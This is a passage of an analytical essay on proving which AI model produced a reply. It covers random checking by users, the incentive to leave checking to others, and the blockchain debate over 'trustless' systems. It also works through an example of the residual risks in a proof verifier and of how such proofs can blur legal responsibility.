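Users are safest if they choose at random which replies to check, and do so only after the replies arrive. A user who has reason to expect to be targeted, such as a hospital or a journalist, can check every reply instead.

### Turning one failed check into a warning

When one user catches a provider cheating, other users benefit only if that user can convince them. Voters who notice a wrong name on a printed ballot cannot show that the voting machine changed it, because they might have pressed the wrong button. In Bernhard and colleagues' exit survey, five of the 44 people who mentioned a changed ballot thought it could have been their own mistake.

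Statistical evidence about AI models leaves room for dispute too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave answers that did not match the official version of the Llama model they were supposed to run. A provider could blame the mismatch on an unusual setting or a different way of storing the weights.

A failed proof can be much stronger evidence, because anyone can run the verifier on it again. But the provider must have signed the prompt, reply and proof together, since otherwise a dishonest user could corrupt a valid proof and blame the provider. If the provider never sends a proof, the user can't show this to others unless the request went through a third party that can confirm it.

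Someone also has to act on the evidence. Bernhard and colleagues consider an election with a margin of 1% and 1,000 voters at each polling place. If voters correct 20% of altered ballots, an attacker can change the result while causing an average of only 1.25 complaints per polling place, which officials could easily dismiss. If voters correct 80%, changing the result causes an average of 20.

Kortum and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite the computer scientist Dan Wallach's argument that one voter's discovery is enough for officials to isolate and examine a machine. Which view is right depends on how seriously officials take a single complaint. A signed proof that fails is a better reason to take a complaint seriously than a voter's memory, but a customer or regulator still has to penalize the provider.

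### Why people may leave the checking to others

Each check takes some effort, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. If one of the 1,000 users stops checking, the chance of catching a provider that cheats everyone falls only from 99.335% to 99.331%. Each user therefore has a reason to leave the checking to the others. If 750 users stop, the chance falls to 71%, and if all of them stop, it falls to zero.

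This problem is less serious than in many other shared tasks, because a few determined checkers can be enough. Competitors would gain from exposing a dishonest provider, and a company that spends millions on AI replies has good reason to pay for a few thousand audits.

App makers could also build random checks into their software, so that users contribute without thinking about it. But if every user runs the same verifier and it has a flaw, a thousand checks may catch no more than a single check would. Lean's developers reduce this danger by including several kernels with Lean, and de Moura asks users to report any disagreement between them.

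### Whether relying on unknown checkers is trust

Users who leave the checking to others still depend on evidence they have not seen, as Hardwig's laypeople do. They trust the checkers in the broad sense of the word, but on Hawley's account they only rely on them, because a stranger who checks proofs out of curiosity has made no commitment to anyone.

Relying on many checkers differs from relying on one auditor, who may leave users with no protection by being careless or taking a bribe. If one of 1,000 users is careless, the others lose almost nothing, and a provider that wanted to buy silence would have to find and pay everyone who might check. Users do not need to know the checkers or think well of them, and some of the best checkers may be rivals hoping to embarrass the provider.

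But users do need to know that someone is checking, because usually their only evidence is that nobody has complained. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider is cheating everyone. If 1,000 people are checking as described, and any of them would report a failure, the absence of complaints lowers that chance to less than 0.1%. If there is a 50% chance that nobody is checking, the absence of complaints lowers it only to about 5%. Checkers can therefore help other users by publishing passed checks as well as failed ones.

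## Whether trust is reduced or only moved

A user with a verifier no longer has to take the provider's word about which model answered, but now depends on cryptographers, programmers and strangers who check on everyone's behalf. Supporters and critics of blockchains have argued since 2008 about whether such a change eliminates trust, and part of their dispute is only about what "trust" means.

### The dispute over "trustless" systems

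Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, described it in 2008 as "a system for electronic transactions without relying on trust". Nakamoto meant trust in a bank, which people who pay online normally rely on to make sure that nobody spends the same money twice. With Bitcoin, thousands of computers keep copies of one ledger and follow a rule for agreeing on its contents, so no single company has that job. But Nakamoto assumed that honest participants would have more computing power than any group of attackers, which is an assumption about how people behave.

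In *Blockchain and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2019) calls Nakamoto's claim "just not true". Bitcoin users still have to trust the cryptography, the software, the computers and the network absolutely, because any one can be a single point of failure. Someone who loses a password or is hacked loses the money, and no bank can reverse the payment.

Schneier also thinks people will always need the power to override the rules. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about a third of its money. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money.

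The cryptocurrency investor Haseeb Qureshi similarly argues in *Why Bitcoin is not trustless* that Bitcoin spreads trust over more parties, including developers, exchanges and the "miners" whose computers add transactions to the ledger. Most users also rely on somebody else's copy of the ledger, since only about 10,000 computers kept a full one when Qureshi wrote. Qureshi thinks Bitcoin requires far more trust than the US dollar, but doesn't consider this a reason to avoid Bitcoin.

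In a 2018 book that Schneier summarises, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach treats blockchains as a new architecture of trust. People can trust each other personally, trust a government to enforce their contracts, or trust an intermediary such as a credit card company. Werbach adds distributed trust, in which people trust the ledger without trusting any particular person who maintains it.

In a 2020 essay, *Trust Models*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin treated trust as a matter of degree. He defined it as any assumption about other people's behaviour, and measured it partly by how many people, out of how many in total, have to behave as expected. A bank's customer needs one particular company to behave well. A system requires much less trust if it works as long as any one of its many participants is honest.

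In November 2025 Buterin, Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner published a "Trustless Manifesto", which supporters can sign on the Ethereum blockchain, according to IQ.wiki's *Trustless Manifesto*. They call for systems that depend on mathematics and consensus, "never on the goodwill of intermediaries". They also warn that trust returns through conveniences, such as letting a company run a user's copy of the ledger. Each convenience is harmless alone, but the companies that provide them can end up deciding who may take part. But Blockworks (2025) reports that the three ask in the manifesto what it means to "trust less", which is a more modest aim than doing without trust.

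### Where they disagree only about the word

Becker and Bodó (2021), in *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, distinguish disagreement about what trust means from disagreement about what blockchains do to it. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask what a Bitcoin user needs. Nakamoto and Schneier would both say that the user doesn't need a bank to prevent double spending but does need the software to be free of serious bugs. On these points they disagree only about the word "trust". Nakamoto uses it for reliance on an intermediary, so he can call the system trustless, while Schneier also uses it for reliance on technology.

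Schneier thinks the new dependence is often worse than the old, while the manifesto's supporters think it is much better. He also thinks someone must be able to override the rules, a power they see as a danger. The DAO case supports Schneier's prediction that people will intervene when enough money is at stake. It does not settle whether they should have, and users who objected kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic.

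Schneier suggests asking how people could abuse trust in the new system, and whether those abuses are better or worse than the ones possible in the old system. Listing everything the user depends on helps answer these questions for FlashProve.

### What a FlashProve user trusts before and after

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other AI company plans to deploy FlashProve, so the user is hypothetical. Suppose a hosting company did adopt it, and the researcher with the medical questions now buys access to Llama 4 Maverick through a routing service, which forwards each request to a host. The table covers only the claim that Maverick gave a particular reply.

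| What the user depends on | Who could fail, by error or by intent | Can outsiders inspect it? | How often the user must trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | | | |
| Hosting company | Managers could approve a cheaper model or misdescribe the one in use | Only by testing replies statistically | Every request |
| Its staff | An engineer could misconfigure a server or alter replies | No | Every request |
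| Routing service | Its operator could send requests to the wrong model, by accident or to save money | Only by testing replies statistically | Every request |
| **After** | | | |
| Hash function | Its designers could have missed a weakness or, less plausibly, planted one | Yes, and cryptographers have studied it for years | Every proof, but the design stays the same |
| Proof that the protocol is sound | Cryptographers could have relied on a bad assumption, or someone could have exploited a bug in Lean | Yes | Once per version |
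| Lean statements | Their writers could have defined the wrong thing | Yes, with knowledge of Lean and cryptography | Once per version |
| Match between paper, Lean protocol and running code | Programmers could have left out a check | Yes, but largely by hand | Whenever one of them changes |
| Verifier program | Its programmers could have made other mistakes, or an intruder could distribute a doctored copy | Yes | Every download or update |
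| User's machine | It could have a fault, or an intruder could control it | Mainly by the user | Every request, as before |
| Source of the commitment | The publisher could attach the wrong model's commitment to a name | Only with access to the weights | Every new commitment |

For this claim, by Buterin's measure, the user previously had to trust the hosting company, the routing service and every employee with access to the servers to behave well, and now doesn't need to trust any of them. Everything in the lower part of the table still has to be right, but one competent reader can expose a fault in the parts that Anthropic has published, provided that such a reader exists.

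The user does not have to trust the prover, but the hosting company does, so proofs can require trust that was not needed before. Pogorelec reports that nobody has formally verified the prover, and a mistake in it could leak information about secret weights.

A commitment binds the provider to specific weights but doesn't prove which model they belong to. Anyone can download Maverick's weights, so an outsider could check a commitment to them with some help from the provider. For a secret model such as Gemini, users must trust Google that the commitment is to that model's weights. They can still verify that today's replies come from the same weights as yesterday's, or from the weights that an evaluator tested. This may matter more than the model's name to someone who relies on test results.

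Each commitment also covers only about 16 million requests, so a service that proved 100 million replies a day would need a new one about every four hours. A dishonest provider could commit to different weights each time. To rule this out, the provider would have to prove that the old and new commitments are to the same weights.

### Three versions of one system

FlashProve exists as a paper, as a protocol written in Lean, and as running code, and Anthropic does not promise that the three agree. The team used Claude to help build the system. Constantin reports that they wrote the main security guarantees as Lean proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. But cryptographers are likely to review the paper, the soundness theorem is about the Lean protocol, and most users would run a fast verifier written in C++. A reviewer who finds no mistake in the paper has therefore not shown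 that the C++ program is safe.

FlashProve also has a slow verifier written in Lean. According to Pogorelec, the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and it agreed with the C++ verifier on every test proof. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) notes that the C++ verifier has no formal guarantee of matching the protocol.

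Agreement between the two verifiers is stronger evidence against some kinds of mistake than others. If the C++ verifier calculated a hash incorrectly, it would reject honest proofs, and the team would notice at once. If it skipped the last of FlashProve's roughly 2,000 sumchecks, both verifiers would still accept every honest proof, and they would disagree only about a dishonest proof that failed that check. To find the mistake, testers would have to think of making such a proof. Chaliasos and colleagues found that missing checks are the most common flaw in systems of this kind.

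A user can reduce this risk by running the Lean verifier on a random sample of proofs. If a provider has exploited a flaw in the C++ verifier to forge 50 of 1,000 proofs, a sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one forgery. The Lean verifier still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, and de Moura expects most of the remaining soundness bugs in Lean's own verified checker to be in those two components.

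Keeping the proofs also helps. If the C++ program skipped a check that the protocol requires, a corrected program can later find any forgeries among them. Saved proofs are less useful if the protocol itself lacks a necessary check.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to show how the risks combine. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hosting company or the router would substitute another model if it could do so undetected. Suppose also a 4% chance of an exploitable flaw in the verifier's code, a 6% chance of one in the formal statement, and a 2% chance that the cheater could get the user to accept the wrong commitment. If these last three chances are independent of the willingness to cheat, multiplying each by 5% gives the chance that the user accepts a substitute because of that weakness.

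| Weak point | Assumed chance that a cheater could use it | Chance that the user accepts a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No proof at all | 100% | 5% |
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Verifier code | 4% | 0.2% |
| Formal statement | 6% | 0.3% |
| Commitment | 2% | 0.1% |
| **Total with a proof** | | **About 0.6%** |

The proof reduces the risk by nearly nine-tenths, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from possible human mistakes. The risk from the cryptography is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Making it a billion times smaller would leave the total at 0.6%, while halving the chance of a flawed statement would reduce the total by a quarter. A company that advertises the strength of its cryptography is therefore emphasizing the smallest source of risk.

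Even 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is too optimistic an estimate of the chance that the cryptography fails, because it assumes that the theory is right and the hash function has no hidden weakness. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a cheater could exploit such a weakness, the user's risk rises by 0.0005 percentage points. That is small compared with the other risks but far larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Independence is a more important assumption. If the company that might cheat also wrote the verifier, it could plant a flaw there. If outside reviewers would miss such a flaw half the time, this risk alone would be 2.5%, so the proof would at best halve the original 5%. The user would then gain more from a thorough outside review of the verifier than from any improvement in the cryptography.

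Installing a verifier can also create risks that the total does not include. The verifier is a new program on the user's machine, and a tampered copy at a hospital could steal patient records as well as accept false proofs.

### One flaw that exposes every user

The average risk can be low even when there is a small chance of a very large failure. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each buy access to a model from a different reseller, and each reseller independently has a 5% chance of being willing to cheat. Without proofs, about 50 hospitals get a substitute model, and there is practically no chance that all 1,000 get one at the same time.

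Now suppose that all the hospitals use the same verifier and the same formal statement. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 90% chance that neither has a usable flaw, in which case only about one reseller succeeds, by getting its customer to accept the wrong commitment. There is about a 10% chance that at least one has such a flaw, and then all of the roughly 50 dishonest resellers can succeed. The average number of hospitals deceived falls from 50 to about six, but the failures now tend to happen together.

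The bad case could also be much worse than 50. The flaw exposes all 1,000 hospitals, and once news of it spreads, resellers who would not otherwise have risked cheating may try it. An intruder who took over the verifier's automatic updates could reach every hospital within a day.

This is Schneier's worry about single points of failure, and it is most serious when one verifier replaces many separate judgements. It would be less serious if all 1,000 hospitals had bought from one company, because that company could already have deceived them all.

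Using different verifiers spreads the risk from programming mistakes, but not the risk that the statement they all check is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version replaces an exact equation with Lean's subtraction, which never goes below 0. As a result, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. All six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even numbers tested, the supposed solution was correct only for 6.

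Sharing a verifier has advantages too. The hospitals could split one $1 million audit and pay $1,000 each, whereas auditing every reseller that thoroughly would cost $1 billion. A single correction to the verifier would also protect all the hospitals.

### Whether the total of trust is conserved

Qureshi writes that with Bitcoin, trust "is not gone, it's just distributed across more parties". This could mean that some trust always remains, which is plausible, or that the total amount of trust never changes, so a proof can only move it.

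The stronger claim depends on how one measures trust, and none of the three measures here stays constant. In the FlashProve example, the number of things to trust rises from three to seven, or to six not counting the user's machine, which mattered before too. Several things that seldom fail can still be safer than one that often does. The second measure, the chance of accepting a false claim, falls from 5% to 0.6%. Buterin's measure falls if enough people inspect the published parts.

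Google DeepMind's proofs about the Signal library are another counterexample. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe millions of lines of proof that depend on a trusted part less than a hundredth as long. Anyone relying on the proofs must also trust Lean's kernel, but the same kernel can check a proof of any length.

The assumed figures are open to challenge, but even if the chance of a flawed verifier were 40% instead of 4%, the total would be about 2.4%, less than half of the original 5%. As long as users keep the same habits, a verifier that only accepts or rejects replies cannot make them accept more false ones.

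### Where moving trust helps

Moving trust is most useful when the new party is easier to watch than the old one, such as when trust moves from an anonymous reseller to the author of a published verifier. It can also help two parties who have no reason to trust each other. A developer and an outside evaluator could agree on one verifier, read its code and use it to settle whether the evaluator tested the model that the public uses.

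Providers could benefit too. Razzaq lists detecting tampered servers among FlashProve's possible uses. An honest company with thousands of machines cannot watch every engineer who has access to them, so it could require proofs from its own servers.

Proofs could also support claims about work that a model did for someone else. Сизов gives the example of a software developer who says that an advanced cybersecurity model has searched the developer's code for vulnerabilities. A proof could show customers that the model produced the vulnerability report. They would still need to see the prompt, because the developer might have left out the worst files. Even then, the developer could have picked the most flattering of several runs.

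BreakerMag's *Bruce Schneier is right about blockchain’s biggest flaw* compares blockchains to vending machines, which depend on other systems of trust but are still more convenient and efficient. Similarly, a verifier could let customers rely on courts and auditors less often, though they would still need them, if a program can settle the routine question of which model answered.

### Where it hides who is responsible

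The manifesto's warning about convenience also applies to AI proofs. Downloading and checking a large proof for every reply is a nuisance, so a provider might offer to run the verifier itself and show a green tick next to each reply. The user would again be trusting the provider completely, because a dishonest one could show the tick without checking anything, yet the tick would make it look as if mathematics had replaced that trust.

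Legal responsibility can also become less clear. Anthropic released FlashProve under the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies software without a warranty and limits its developers' liability. A hospital that relied on a provider's promise could sue if the provider broke it. If a flawed verifier accepts a forged proof, the provider has still broken its promise, but it can cite the accepted proof as evidence that it did not. The hospital now relies on the verifier's developers, who probably owe it nothing, instead of on a provider with a duty to it, although it may be less likely to need a remedy at all.

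Bitcoin users have a similar problem when the software goes wrong. Becker and Bodó cite the legal scholar Angela Walch, who asks whether users trust the technology or the people behind it. She has argued that some blockchain developers resemble fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first. Calling a system "trustless" makes it easier to overlook these developers.

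Proofs can obscure responsibility in mathematics as well. OpenAI listed only itself as author on the 722 papers it released in October 2026, which is highly unusual in the field. Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that the company clearly meant its mathematicians to remain anonymous. When the Lean code for a paper does not prove the paper's main theorem, readers have no named mathematician to ask.

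A provider could promise in its contracts to compensate customers for any false proof, even if someone else's code was at fault. It would then have a financial reason to have the verifier audited, and a customer such as a hospital would not have to work out which programmer had made the mistake.
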